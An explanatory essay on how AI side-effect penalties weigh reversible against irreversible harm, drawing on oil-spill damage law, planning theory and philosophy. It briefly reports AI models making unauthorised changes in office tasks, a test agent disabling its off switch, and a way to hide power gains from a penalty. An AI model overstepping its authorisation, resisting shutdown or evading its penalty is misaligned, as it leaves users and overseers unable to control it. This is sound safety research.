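# Weighing reversible and irreversible harm in AI impact measures

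## Side-effect penalties and claims for environmental damage

An impact measure quantifies how much an artificial intelligence (AI) system has changed the world. Designers subtract it as a penalty from the system's reward, the score the system learns to increase, to discourage changes unrelated to its task. A side effect is a change that the system causes but its task did not require. Some side effects can be reversed, as when someone shuts a door that a robot left open or an administrator restores a file from a backup. Others are permanent. An impact measure has to weight both kinds, and the weights determine what the system does when it must choose between risking many small, repairable harms and risking a single permanent one.

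Officials who assess oil spills also have to weigh reversible and irreversible harm. In the United States, they use a legal and scientific procedure called natural resource damage assessment to determine what a polluter owes for harm to public natural resources such as marshes, fish and birds. Some of these resources recover in a few years and some never do. For about three decades, officials have counted both kinds of loss in one account.

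### The side-effects problem

A designer can subtract reward for knocking over a particular vase, but *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that it may not be possible to identify and penalise every disruption in advance. The paper suggests penalising "change to the environment" in general, or giving the system a limited budget of impact. It gives two reasons why such a crude approach might work. Side effects are probably bad on average, since the existing state of things may reflect what people want. They are also similar across tasks. For example, knocking over furniture is a mistake for nearly any robot. The first reason is only a presumption, and it weakens wherever the existing state suits nobody.

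Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use two examples to distinguish the damage a penalty should prevent from the damage it should allow. In the first, a robot must get from point A to point B quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the second, a robot must make an omelette. Both robots will break something by default, and the damage is irreversible in both cases. But the first robot can go around the vase and lose only a little time, while the second has to break eggs to do its task. A ban on all irreversible acts would therefore protect the vase but also prevent the second robot from making the omelette.

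Their alternative is a penalty for side effects, described in terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, such as where the robot stands and whether the vase is whole. An *action* is what the system does next, and a *policy* is the rule it uses to pick actions. The *reward* is the number it receives for taking an action in a state. The *discount factor*, written $\gamma$, is a number below 1 that multiplies a gain or loss once for each step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1 today.

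At each time step $t$ the system is in state $s_t$, takes action $a_t$ and ends up in state $s_{t+1}$. Krakovna and colleagues subtract the penalty from what the task pays, which leaves the system with

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}, b_{t+1}).$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, and $b_{t+1}$ is the baseline, the state of the world against which the designer measures change. The deviation measure $d$ measures how far the actual state is from the baseline, and the scaling factor $\beta$ converts that distance into units of reward.

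Suppose, for illustration, that any breakage, of vase or eggs, counts once as a deviation of 1. The short cut through the vase saves time worth 0.1 of reward, and the omelette is worth 10. With $\beta = 1$ the robot walks around the vase, because it would lose 1 to gain 0.1, but it still breaks the eggs, because it gains 10 for a loss of 1. Any $\beta$ between 0.1 and 10 gives the same behaviour. With a smaller $\beta$ the robot would break the vase too, and with a larger one it would not make the omelette.

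$\beta$ sets how heavily impact as a whole is penalized. How a broken vase compares with a door left open depends on $d$ and the baseline, not on $\beta$. According to the summary of this literature in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), the usual baseline is a world in which the system takes no action. For $d$, Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which averages the loss of reachability (how reliably and quickly the system can get from one state to another) over all states. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) add a third component, a model good enough to predict an action's effects.

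The problem also occurs in real AI models. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven models, a generation behind the newest ones, on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models made at least one change that the user had not authorised in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Ambiguous requests caused much of this. If a user asked for Alice's "Q3 Plan" email to be forwarded and two messages had that subject, a model would often pick one and send it without asking. On tasks with no such ambiguity, 4.1% of the successful runs still included an unauthorised change.

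The researchers recorded whether each unauthorised change was visible outside the workplace, but they did not score how serious its consequences were. A stray comment on an internal ticket, which a colleague can delete, and a cancelled meeting series, which someone has to rebuild, each count as one violation. Some errors cannot be undone, as when OpenAI's GPT-5 mistakenly deleted a virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs in a data centre) on Microsoft's Azure cloud service during the tests for *TheMCPCompany* (2025).

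### Claims for damage to public resources

If an oil spill ruins a fishing season, the people who fish can claim their lost profits. Claims for harm to wild birds and tidal marshes are harder, because the common law traditionally required injury to somebody's private property and limited recovery to financial losses. The US Congress provided for such claims over oil spills in the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which it passed after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled its cargo in Alaska in 1989. Under the Act's provisions on public resources, in the *Natural resources* section of the U.S. Code, the claimants are trustees, officials whom the president, state governors, tribal governing bodies or foreign governments designate to act for the public or for a tribe.

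Brighton, Glaser and King (2024) explain in *Natural Resource Damages Under CERCLA and OPA* that only trustees may bring such a claim. (CERCLA is an older statute that covers hazardous substances, and OPA is the Oil Pollution Act.) Several trustees often share one claim. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout, thirteen agencies from the five Gulf Coast states worked with four federal trustees on a joint assessment.

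A claim has three parts, which the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the federal trustee for coastal and marine resources, lays out in NOAA's *Habitat Equivalency Analysis* (1995):

1. The cost of *primary restoration*, work that returns the damaged thing itself to its baseline. On an oiled salt marsh this might mean replanting the grass or replacing contaminated sediment. The baseline is the condition that would have existed at that time without the spill.
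2. Compensation for *interim loss*, the loss between the injury and full recovery. A marsh that takes nine years to recover gives less food and shelter to animals, and less protection from storms, in each of those years. Economists call these benefits *services*: what a resource does for people or for other resources.
3. The reasonable cost of assessing the damage.

The Act lets trustees spend what they recover only on restoration and its associated costs. The second part, the payment for interim loss, therefore funds *compensatory restoration*, extra work that is often at another site, rather than going to the people who went without. *The role of ecosystem services in USA natural resource liability litigation* (Jones and DiPinto, 2018) describes how this changed what trustees estimate. Regulations from the 1980s had them estimate how much money would make the public whole, whereas the 1996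 regulations for the Oil Pollution Act have them estimate how much restoration would. For ecological losses, they almost always use habitat equivalency analysis, which sizes a restoration project so that its discounted gains equal the discounted losses.

The first two parts of a claim trade off against each other. Trustees can leave an oiled marsh to recover by itself, which costs nothing in primary restoration but prolongs the interim loss and so requires a larger compensatory project. Replanting costs more at the start but shortens the interim loss. If the marsh will never recover fully, NOAA counts the interim loss in perpetuity, so a permanent loss is counted in the same way as a temporary one, but with no end date.

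The European Union's Environmental Liability Directive, *Directive 2004/35/EC* (2004), distinguishes three kinds of remediation for damage to water, protected species and natural habitats. *Primary* remediation returns the damaged resource to its baseline condition, or towards it. *Complementary* remediation makes up for whatever primary remediation fails to restore, if necessary at another site. *Compensatory* remediation makes up for the interim losses. The directive therefore treats the permanent shortfall as a separate category, whereas American trustees deal with it through replacement projects and a perpetual interim loss.

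| What the polluter must make good | Oil Pollution Act | Environmental Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| The damaged resource itself | Primary restoration | Primary remediation |
| A shortfall that never recovers | Replacement or purchase of an equivalent; interim loss runs on in perpetuity | Complementary remediation |
| The loss before recovery | Compensatory restoration | Compensatory remediation |
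| The work of measuring the damage | Assessment costs | Assessment costs, recoverable from the operator |

Neither scheme pays individuals for harm to a public resource, and the directive expressly gives private parties no right to compensation for environmental damage. Under the directive, the longer a site takes to reach baseline, the more compensatory remediation the operator owes, other things being equal. The directive also lets authorities accept slower or incomplete repair of the damaged site if the operator provides enough remediation elsewhere, for instance because the equivalent costs less there. This presupposes a rate of exchange between repairing the damaged site and providing a replacement elsewhere. An impact measure that records only whether the system can return to an earlier state lacks such a rate.

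### The common problem

Both practices assign a number to a change without a full list of what people value. Naiff and Goel illustrate the difficulty for AI with an absurd case. Suppose a system learns that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that the planets' orbits will shift within a billion years as a result. A measure based on displaced mass would rate this as a larger impact than killing every human. The measure therefore has to include some idea of what matters, even though designers took up impact measures partly to avoid writing all of it down. One proposal in Naiff and Goel's review is to track billions of features of the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, and to penalise departures from their expected values.

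Jones and DiPinto report that trustees study a limited but representative set of habitats and species and infer the damage to the rest. Trustees typically monitor only one indicator or a handful. An obvious objection is that the wrong indicator will miss the damage, and a polluter with money at stake has a strong incentive to raise it in court.

Damage assessment has survived such challenges in court. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. confirmed that damages include the cost of restoration and the value lost in the meantime, including the value people place on resources they never use directly. Federal courts also accepted habitat equivalency analysis in the few cases that parties litigated to judgment. Two of these cases concerned sea grass in Florida, where treasure hunters destroyed 1.6 acres and dredging equipment tore up 2.1 acres. Later rulings in 2008 and 2012 applied the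 method to burnt national forest land.

The record of these claims is useful but thin. Most claims settle, and Brighton and colleagues, two of whom work at the US Justice Department, count relatively few judicial decisions on the statutes. The rules also favour the trustee, because a court presumes that an assessment is correct if it follows the federal regulations for oil spills, unless the polluter shows otherwise. Jones and DiPinto's favourable account of the method comes partly from inside NOAA, which brings such claims. Still, judges have examined the numbers in these assessments against an opponent's objections, whereas Krakovna and colleagues tried their penalties on small grid puzzles that they call simplistic.

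Trustees make a claim after the damage, but the prospect of a claim can influence an operator beforehand, just as a penalty has to influence a system before it acts. The European Union justified its directive partly by arguing that operators who expect to pay will take more care. A liability that an operator can foresee works much as $\beta \, d$ does in the formula above, since both count against the gain from acting.

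Side-effect penalties and claims for environmental damage both have to weigh repairable harm against permanent harm. Suppose each harm removes the same unit, such as an acre of marsh or one database. A repairable harm removes it for a time $T$, after which it comes back in full, while a permanent harm removes it forever. Let $N(T)$ be the number of repairable harms of duration $T$ that weigh as much as one permanent harm. If only the loss immediately after the damage counts, the two harms are equal and $N = 1$ for every $T$. Adding up all the lost years without discounting later ones makes $N$ infinite. A usable weighting has to fall between these extremes, and $N$ should shrink as $T$ grows, since a repair that takes a century is almost no repair at all.

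AI researchers do not appear to have applied methods from environmental damage assessment to this question. Four searches of arXiv, the preprint server where they post much of their work, found no AI paper that does so. The only result that mentions habitat equivalency analysis, *Natural resources balance sheets accounting* (2024), is about resource accounts for the Chinese province of Shaanxi. The searches did not cover law and economics journals or blogs, so an earlier attempt may exist there. Unless one is found, any formula that combines the two fields is a new derivation from their separate literatures, with no published result to support it.

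The search found two related papers, though neither directly addresses the topic. *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* (2023) covers environmental impact assessment, which forecasts a project's effects before approval rather than working out what is owed for damage already done. *SafetyAnalyst* (2024), which is about moderating AI behaviour, comes closer with a four-level scale of severity. "Minor" harm is reversible and temporary, "significant" harm is reversible with considerable effort, "substantial" harm is not easily reversible if at all, and "major" harm is irreversible. The levels also differ in how far the harm spreads, from isolated to systemic, so reversibility never varies alone. The definitions rank a permanent harm above a repairable one but don't specify how many repairable harms would equal one permanent harm.

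## What it means for a harm to be reversible

To say how many repairable harms equal one permanent harm, one has to know when a harm counts as repaired. The word "reversible" covers at least four outcomes. After an oil spill on a salt marsh, someone who calls the damage reversible could mean any of these:

- *Exact return*: the marsh goes back to the state it was in before the spill, down to the individual plants.
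- *Recovery of function*: the same marsh again feeds as many fish and blunts as many storms, although different plants grow there.
- *Replacement by an equivalent*: the oiled marsh stays barren, but a new marsh elsewhere does the same work.
- *Compensation*: the people who lost the marsh receive something else that they value, such as money.

Computer files can routinely be restored exactly, because a backup can match the original in every bit, but this is rare for anything physical. A replacement has to do the same job as the lost thing, whereas compensation only has to be worth enough to whoever lost it. *Irreversible Social Change* (Pols and Romijn, 2013) borrows an example in which a loaf of bread might compensate someone for the loss of a glass of water but could not replace it.

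Scientists often call changes reversible or irreversible without defining the terms. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, found 91 scientific articles that relied on one of the two concepts, for instance to classify results. In 74.7% of them, the writers never defined it.

### Undoing an action in a planning problem

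The strictest definition comes from automated planning, the branch of AI that looks for sequences of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining ActionReversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, work with a simple model in which a state $s$ is the set of facts that are true at a given moment. An action $a$ has preconditions, the facts that must hold before anyone can take it. It also has a list of facts that it makes true, $add(a)$, and a list that it makes false, $del(a)$. Taking the action in state $s$ produces the state

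$$a[s] = (s \setminus del(a)) \cup add(a).$$

The action is reversible over a set of states $S$ if, for every state $s$ in $S$ where someone can take it, there is a sequence of further actions $\pi$ such that

$$\pi[a[s]] = s.$$

If $S$ contains every conceivable state, planners call the action universally reversible. They can also restrict $S$ to the states a system could reach from a particular starting point, which makes the condition easier to meet.

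Reversibility is *uniform* if one sequence $\pi$ works for every state in $S$, and non-uniform if the right sequence depends on the starting state. Suppose the action "make sure the lamp is on" is available whether or not the lamp is already lit. If the lamp was off before, switching it off restores the earlier state, and if it was on, leaving it alone does. No single sequence works in both cases, since the lamp ends up on either way and nothing in the room shows whether it was on before. Non-uniform reversal therefore depends on a record of the earlier state. If an assistant overwrites a calendar entry without saving the old one, the user may be able to edit the entry but not know what it used to say.

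*Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions* (Med, Chrpa and colleagues, 2024) extends the definition to actions with several possible outcomes. An action is *weakly* reversible if its effects can be undone with luck, and *strongly* reversible if some policy is sure to undo them eventually. In the paper's example, someone airs a room by opening a door and a window. Closing the window in a draught might break it, and no available action repairs a broken window, so airing the room is only weakly reversible. If the window cannot break once the door is closed, airing the room is strongly reversible, because the person can keep pushing the door until it shuts and then close the window safely.

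However, "eventually" has no deadline. The guarantee assumes that whenever someone tries an action, each of its possible outcomes has some chance of occurring. A repair that works once in a million attempts would still make an action strongly reversible, provided that failed attempts do no damage and nobody stops trying.

Even in such simplified worlds, it can be hard to determine whether an action is reversible. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2026), in *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning*, study models whose actions apply to any object of a kind, such as loading any package into any truck. They show that no algorithm can decide reversibility in every case if any logical formula may be used to describe the set of states. With a fixed list of objects, an algorithm exists, but the memory it needs can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

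The planners' definition requires an exact return, but only for the facts on the list. If the list includes "the bucket is full" and omits what is in the bucket, refilling it with different water counts as a perfect reversal.

### By whom, by when and at what cost

Without some limit on which facts count, nothing is reversible. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that time runs only one way, so a couple who spend July in Greece can never spend that July anywhere else. Even an easy divorce doesn't change the fact that two people were once married. Pols and Romijn add that with unlimited time, energy and resources, people could in principle undo the effects of any change, so nothing would be irreversible. They reject any definition that makes every change irreversible or every change reversible.

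Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, separates thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word and asks whether each is purely descriptive or partly a value judgment. In the thermodynamic sense, a process is irreversible if it increases total entropy (roughly, disorder), and every real process does so at least slightly. Stirring milk into coffee and burning down a forest are both irreversible in this sense, so anyone who applies the word only to the forest is also judging which changes matter.

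One way to spell out such a standard is to add conditions to the planners' equation. A change from $s$ to $s'$ is reversible for a party $X$ if $X$ has a course of action $\pi$ that takes at most time $T$, costs at most $C$, and gives

$$\pi[s'] \approx s,$$

where $\approx$ means "the same in every respect that matters". The planners' version sets no limit on $T$ or $C$ and requires every listed fact to match. Changing any one of these terms can turn a reversible harm into an irreversible one.

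Pols and Romijn define irreversibility relative to a party $X$. A change is irreversible for $X$ if its effects will last at least as long as $X$ does, $X$ cannot get the means to undo them, and the change either destroys something that $X$ has reason to think irreplaceable or creates something, such as nuclear waste, that has no equivalent. A government can repeal a law that an individual citizen cannot. When Tanzania leased farmland to foreign investors for 99 years, the change was temporary for the country but permanent for the smallholders who had worked the land.

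The deadline $T$ varies even more. Buhr and colleagues found that 54.9% of the articles measured reversibility over decades, centuries or millennia, while 18.7% gave no clear timescale. Two influential studies of climate tipping points used both a "political" horizon of under 100 years and an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. Losing ice that takes 500 years to grow back is irreversible on the political horizon but reversible on the ethical one.

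Reversibility is a matter of degree because some effects cost more to reverse than others. Sunstein suggests asking how much it would cost to reverse an effect instead of whether anyone can. People can replant a forest at great expense, and a firm that regrets buying computers can resell them for less than it paid. Economists call the firm's loss a sunk cost and consider the purchase irreversible to that extent.

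All these conditions concern what $X$ *can* do, and $X$ might not do it. Sunstein discusses a 1989 ruling in which Judge Stephen Breyer considered whether courts should halt public works that officials had approved without a proper environmental review. The government could in principle demolish a nearly finished project if a later review went against it, but Breyer was concerned that officials are much less willing to tear something down than to leave it unbuilt. Pols and Romijn similarly conclude that although a later government might repeal an unjust law, policymakers should evaluate the law as permanent unless it has an expiry date. In software, *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that looks for a way to undo an AI agent's action before allowing it. The paper describes the path the tool finds as a hypothesis, not proof that recovery will succeed.

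### Which differences matter

The hardest term to define is $\approx$. *Reversible changes* (Stuart Armstrong, 2019) illustrates the problem with a robot that has to cross a shallow pool. A bucket of water stands at the edge, and the robot's quickest route involves kicking it in. The bucket water has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool water. If people care only about having a bucketful of water, the kick is fully reversible, because someone can refill the bucket from the pool. If they need the exact salt balance for an industrial process, reversing the kick takes a lot of work. If the water is from the last bath that somebody's husband took before he died, the kick can't be reversed.

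The physical event is the same in all three cases. Armstrong concludes that any measure of irreversibility needs some information about human preferences. He argues that the robot cannot play it safe by always avoiding the bucket, because almost any act is irreversible by *some* standard, and a robot that avoided all such acts would do nothing.

Other researchers suggested ways around this problem in the discussion under the post. Michael Cohen suggested that a penalty could depend on how expensive the water would be to recreate, which would protect the industrial mixture without reference to anybody's wishes. Donald Hobson proposed looking at later physical consequences, so that a difference in salts would matter if it would make a nuclear reactor explode, but not if the water is going into the pool anyway. Both ideas deal well with the industrial bucket, but neither protects the bath water,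 which is chemically cheap to copy and whose loss causes no explosion.

Victoria Krakovna, lead author on the relative reachability paper, agreed with Armstrong that a measure with no information about values cannot distinguish a precious bucket from an ordinary one. But she thought the designer would need to supply fairly little of that information. A low scaling factor $\beta$ would let a robot kick the bucket on its way to put out a fire. Extra weight on particular states could reflect the value of the water, and the system might infer those weights from how people have arranged the world. Armstrong accepted this, since people with very different values can still agree on what counts as a low impact. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Krakovna again used the bucket as an example of a case where one needs to know something about what people want.

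A disclosed secret raises a different difficulty, because the important part of the earlier state was what other people did not know. Suppose an assistant emails a patient's diagnosis to the wrong address. Deleting the message restores the mailbox, but the recipient still knows the diagnosis. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) classifies sending an email as a software action that the sender cannot exactly undo but can make up for with a correction. A correction works for a wrong meeting time but not for the diagnosis, which is true. If a password leaks, the owner can change it, which makes the account as secure as before even though the old password remains known. It can also be unclear whether a repair worked, since a recipient's promise to delete every copy is hard to check. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) mentions losses for which outsiders may never know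 whether the remedy was enough.

Death rules out both exact return and recovery of function for the person who dies. The victim's employer can hire a replacement and the family can receive damages, but neither remedy helps the victim. As Sunstein observes, a destroyed refrigerator is also gone forever. But its owner will usually be content with another one, so most people would call that loss repairable.

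An extinct species is harder to classify. Buhr and colleagues give extinction as an example of categorical irreversibility, where no reversal is possible even in principle. Pols and Romijn instead call it reversible given unlimited time and resources, though irreversible from humanity's point of view. (Auke Pols is an author of both papers.) Suppose geneticists edit the genome of a living relative until the animal looks, grazes and breeds like the lost one. For a grassland that needs grazing, this is recovery of function. But Pols and Romijn note that if the Javan rhinoceros died out and another large herbivore took over its role, people who value the species itself could still regard the loss as irreversible. Whether a very close genetic copy would satisfy them depends on what makes an animal a member of a species. A good enough copy reverses the extinction if membership depends on genes,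 but not if it depends on descent, because the edited animal's ancestors belonged to another species.

### Forgeries and restored land

The same dispute arises over works of art. If a fire destroys a painting, a replica might match it in every brushstroke, and visitors could learn as much from the replica as they did from the original. Many would still say that the painting is gone. The philosopher Robert Elliot built an argument about nature on this intuition in his article *Faking Nature* (1982). His target was the promise, typically from a mining company, that it may destroy a wild place because it will put back something just as good. The argument runs roughly as follows:

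1. Part of the value of some wild places comes from their origin, since natural processes made them and people did not.
2. A restored place has a different origin, however closely it resembles the old one, because people destroyed what was there and then designed its successor.
3. A difference in origin can make a difference in value even when nobody can see it, as with a perfect forgery.
4. A perfect restoration therefore lacks part of the value of the original.

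The second premise is hard to deny, and the forgery example makes the third plausible. Elliot also asks the reader to imagine admiring a delicate carving and then learning that its maker killed someone for the bone. The object has not changed, but few people would value it as they did before.

Most of the disagreement concerns the first premise and what follows from the conclusion. Diseases are natural, so being natural isn't enough to make a thing good. Elliot can accept this, since he needs to claim only that natural origin adds to the value of places that are worth having. Sunstein, who cites a similar claim about wild rivers from Robert Goodin's *Green Political Theory* (1992), acknowledges that the idea that naturalness has value may seem "implausible or contentious". A place's origin can also be more or less natural. If a forest regrows from its own seeds after logging, people are part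 of its history, but natural processes did most of the rebuilding.

Andrew Light, in *Ecological Restoration and the Culture of Nature* (2000), argues that the comparison with forgery fits a company that offers restoration as an excuse for destruction, which he calls malicious restoration, but not people who repair damage that others did long ago. He compares these people to conservators cleaning a damaged painting, which is not considered forgery. Eric Katz, in *The Big Lie* (1992), goes further than Elliot and argues that a restored landscape is not nature at all, because it is an artefact designed for human purposes.

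In a planner's terms, Elliot adds the fact "people did not make this" to the description of the state. No action can make that fact true again once it is false, so every restoration fails the test of exact return. Elliot does not establish how much the missing fact is worth, so someone who accepts his argument could hold that a restored marsh has 99% of the original's value, or 40%. Either way, part of the harm ends when the marsh functions again, and the rest is permanent.

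### Sunstein's two conceptions

A permanent harm is not necessarily a serious one. Sunstein notes that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, as is losing a tiny forest with no wildlife if nobody can restore it, but neither loss calls for special precautions. On the simplest view, irreversibility matters only because it makes a serious harm more serious. Sunstein thinks people who stress irreversibility usually have one of two further ideas in mind.

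The first meaning of irreversibility comes from environmental economics. An irreversible act gives up the chance to decide differently once we know more, and economists call the value of that chance option value. This supports an extra penalty on irreversible acts under uncertainty. Sunstein considers this meaning the better fit for climate change, because the size of the damage is uncertain and greenhouse gases stay in the air for centuries.

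The second conception comes from environmental ethics and fits the extinction of species better. Some losses are *incommensurable* with money or other goods. People do not value a species in the way they value money, and nothing they could buy would replace it. Sunstein adds that such things are not infinitely valuable. People pay a limited amount to protect an endangered animal, just as they take some precautions for their children and decline others. This conception therefore does not determine how much weight an irreversible harm should get, but it does explain why even a large sum can fail to compensate for one. The US Supreme Court took a similar position in 1987, when it rejected a general presumption that environmental harm is irreparable but said that money can seldom remedy it adequately.

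Neither conception supports a flat ban on irreversible acts, because every option may involve irreversible losses. Cutting emissions requires spending that nobody can recover, and it may lead a country to build nuclear plants, which carry permanent risks. In one case Sunstein cites, an order to stop work on a logging road would have kept diseased trees in place and let the infection spread through national forests.

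## How AI side-effect penalties score reversible and irreversible changes

An impact measure penalizes irreversible acts through its deviation measure $d$, which compares the actual state $s$ with the baseline state $b$. The measures that researchers have proposed since 2018 differ mainly in how heavily they penalize a change the system could still undo, and in whether a second permanent loss adds to the penalty for the first.

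### The length of the way back

Most of these measures start from reachability. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state $y$ from a state $x$ as

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the system needs to get from $x$ to $y$ under policy $\pi$. The maximum selects the best policy, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance. A state that is certainly ten steps away has reachability $\gamma^{10}$. If no route exists, $N$ is infinite and the reachability is 0. The discount factor in this formula need not equal the one for rewards.

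The simplest deviation measure is *unreachability*, the difficulty of getting back to the baseline:

$$d_{UR}(s;b) = 1 - R(s;b).$$

If the quickest way to undo a change takes $n$ steps and always works, the penalty is $1-\gamma^n$. The penalty for a permanent change is 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty is about 0.096 for a change that takes ten steps to undo, 0.63 for a hundred steps and 0.99 for five hundred, so a change that is very slow to undo is penalized almost as much as a permanent one. If harms are penalized one at a time, ten or eleven that each take ten steps to undo add up to about the same penalty as one permanent harm.

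Setting $\gamma = 1$ removes the discounting. Reachability is then the highest probability of ever getting back, so a change that the system can certainly undo gets no penalty, however long the repair takes. Like the planners' "strong" reversibility, this version counts a change as reversible even if the repair works only once in a million attempts. If the system can try at every step, the penalty for that change is 0, compared with 0.9999 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

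Discounting has a drawback too, since it slightly penalizes harmless acts. A robot that takes one step away from where it would otherwise be standing receives a penalty of 0.01, even if it disturbs nothing.

### One vase or a hundred

The more serious fault of the unreachability penalty is that it can't exceed 1. Breaking one vase makes the baseline unreachable, so a robot that breaks one gets the same penalty as a robot that breaks a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues call this magnitude insensitivity. It matters most when the task itself requires an irreversible change. Once the omelette robot has cracked its first egg, it gets no further penalty for setting the kitchen on fire or for leaving the fridge open.

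Their solution, relative reachability, compares the two states by everything the system could reach from each:

$$d_{RR}(s;b) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(b;x) - R(s;x),\, 0\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all states and $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. For each state $x$, the formula measures the loss of reachability compared with the baseline and counts a gain as zero. If the system can return to the baseline in $n$ steps, it can reach any $x$ by going back first, so no state's reachability falls by more than $1-\gamma^n$. The penalty for a permanent change grows with the number of states it makes unreachable.

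To compare the measures, Krakovna and colleagues used a puzzle called Box from AI Safety Gridworlds, a collection of small test environments. A box blocks a robot's way to its goal. On the shortest route, the robot pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays permanently. On a slightly longer route, the robot pushes the box to the right and can push it back later. Strictly speaking, both moves are irreversible, because after pushing the box back the robot is on the other side of it and can't return to its starting position.

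The robot earned 50 points for reaching the goal and lost 1 point for each move. It learned by trial and error over 10,000 attempts, and the researchers repeated the training with 20 random seeds. For each penalty, they tried eight values of the scaling factor $\beta$ between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that performed best. On their scale, the longer route scores 1 and the corner scores 0.

A robot with no penalty scored 0. With every baseline, a robot with the unreachability penalty also scored 0, while robots with the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties scored close to 1. The researchers chose $\beta$ using a performance score that the robot did not receive and that a designer would not normally have, which favoured the penalties. This makes the failure of unreachability more convincing, because none of the eight values of $\beta$ helped. The success of the other two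 penalties shows only that a good value of $\beta$ exists for this puzzle.

### Goals instead of states

People usually care less about which states a system can reach than about what anyone can still achieve. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, therefore measure attainable utility, the amount of reward the system could still obtain under each of a set of goals. The designer supplies $m$ auxiliary reward functions, one for each goal. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most discounted reward the system can collect for goal $i$ if it takes action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\varnothing$ stand for doing nothing. The penalty is

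$$\lambda \, \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The factor $\lambda$ has the same role as $\beta$. The denominator makes the penalty a fraction of what the system could obtain by doing nothing, so the designer can set $\lambda$ without knowing how large the rewards are. The goals need not resemble anything people want. Turner and colleagues drew them at random, and in a version of the Box puzzle, five random goals were enough to keep the robot from pushing the crate into the corner.

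A proof in Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, limits what a reversible change can cost. Suppose every goal pays between 0 and 1 per step. The most that any goal can be worth is then $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$. If the system can undo its action in $n$ steps, the worst outcome is that it earns nothing on the way back and the full amount afterwards. Its loss on any goal is therefore at most

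$$\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a change that takes ten steps to repair gets a penalty of at most 9.6, and a permanent change gets at most 100. The ratio of the first limit to the second is $1-\gamma^n$, the same as for unreachability. These are only upper limits, and a permanent change that affects none of the goals gets no penalty.

Relative reachability penalises only losses, while attainable utility penalises gains as well. Turner and colleagues included gains to discourage systems from avoiding shutdown. If a system predicts that its operators will switch it off, disabling the off switch keeps every goal attainable, which counts as a gain. In their test, a version that penalised only losses disabled the switch, and the full version did not. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that a penalty on gains also discourages improvements that people would welcome.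 Naiff and Goel review an argument that a system can build a second system to hold the extra power, so that its own abilities appear unchanged. This gets around a penalty on gains but not a penalty on losses.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from a reason for caring about side effects: somebody may want the system to do another task in the same place afterwards. They pay the system a bonus for keeping such tasks possible:

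$$r_{\text{aux}} = \beta \, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\,N_i(b))}\right].$$

Each future task $i$ is to reach a particular state, and $F(i)$ is the probability that task $i$ comes next, which the paper sets equal for all states. $N_i(s)$ and $N_i(b)$ are the numbers of steps task $i$ would take from the actual state $s$ and from the baseline $b$. $D(s)$ is 1 once the current task is over and $1-\gamma$ before that, because the paper treats $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the current task ends at any given step.

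The maximum in the exponent means the system earns no bonus for making a task easier than it would have been. In a world without chance, this gives the system the same incentives as relative reachability. A delay also lowers the reward less for distant tasks. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a ten-step delay lowers the reward by about 0.095 for a task that was one step away but only 0.035 for a task that was a hundred steps away, before multiplying by the task's probability.

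If the only possible future task is to return to the starting state, the bonus rewards only reversibility. The paper compares that special case with the full version on the Box puzzle and on two puzzles where a robot collects coins among movable boxes. The coins disappear when the robot takes them, so the task can't be done reversibly. The table gives the average number of side effects per attempt.

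| Auxiliary reward | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 0 | 0 | Ran out of memory |
| Future tasks, neural-network estimate | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Rewarding reversibility did no better than having no safeguard. The robot lost that reward whatever it did, so it took the quickest route and pushed boxes against walls.

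The next table shows each measure's penalty for a single change, before any scaling factor. The future-tasks row assumes a deterministic environment.

| Deviation measure | Change the system can undo in $n$ steps | Permanent change |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, undiscounted | 0 | 1 |
| Unreachability, discounted | $1-\gamma^n$ | 1 |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted | 0 | Share of states lost |
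| Relative reachability, discounted | At most $1-\gamma^n$ | Average reachability lost, at most 1 |
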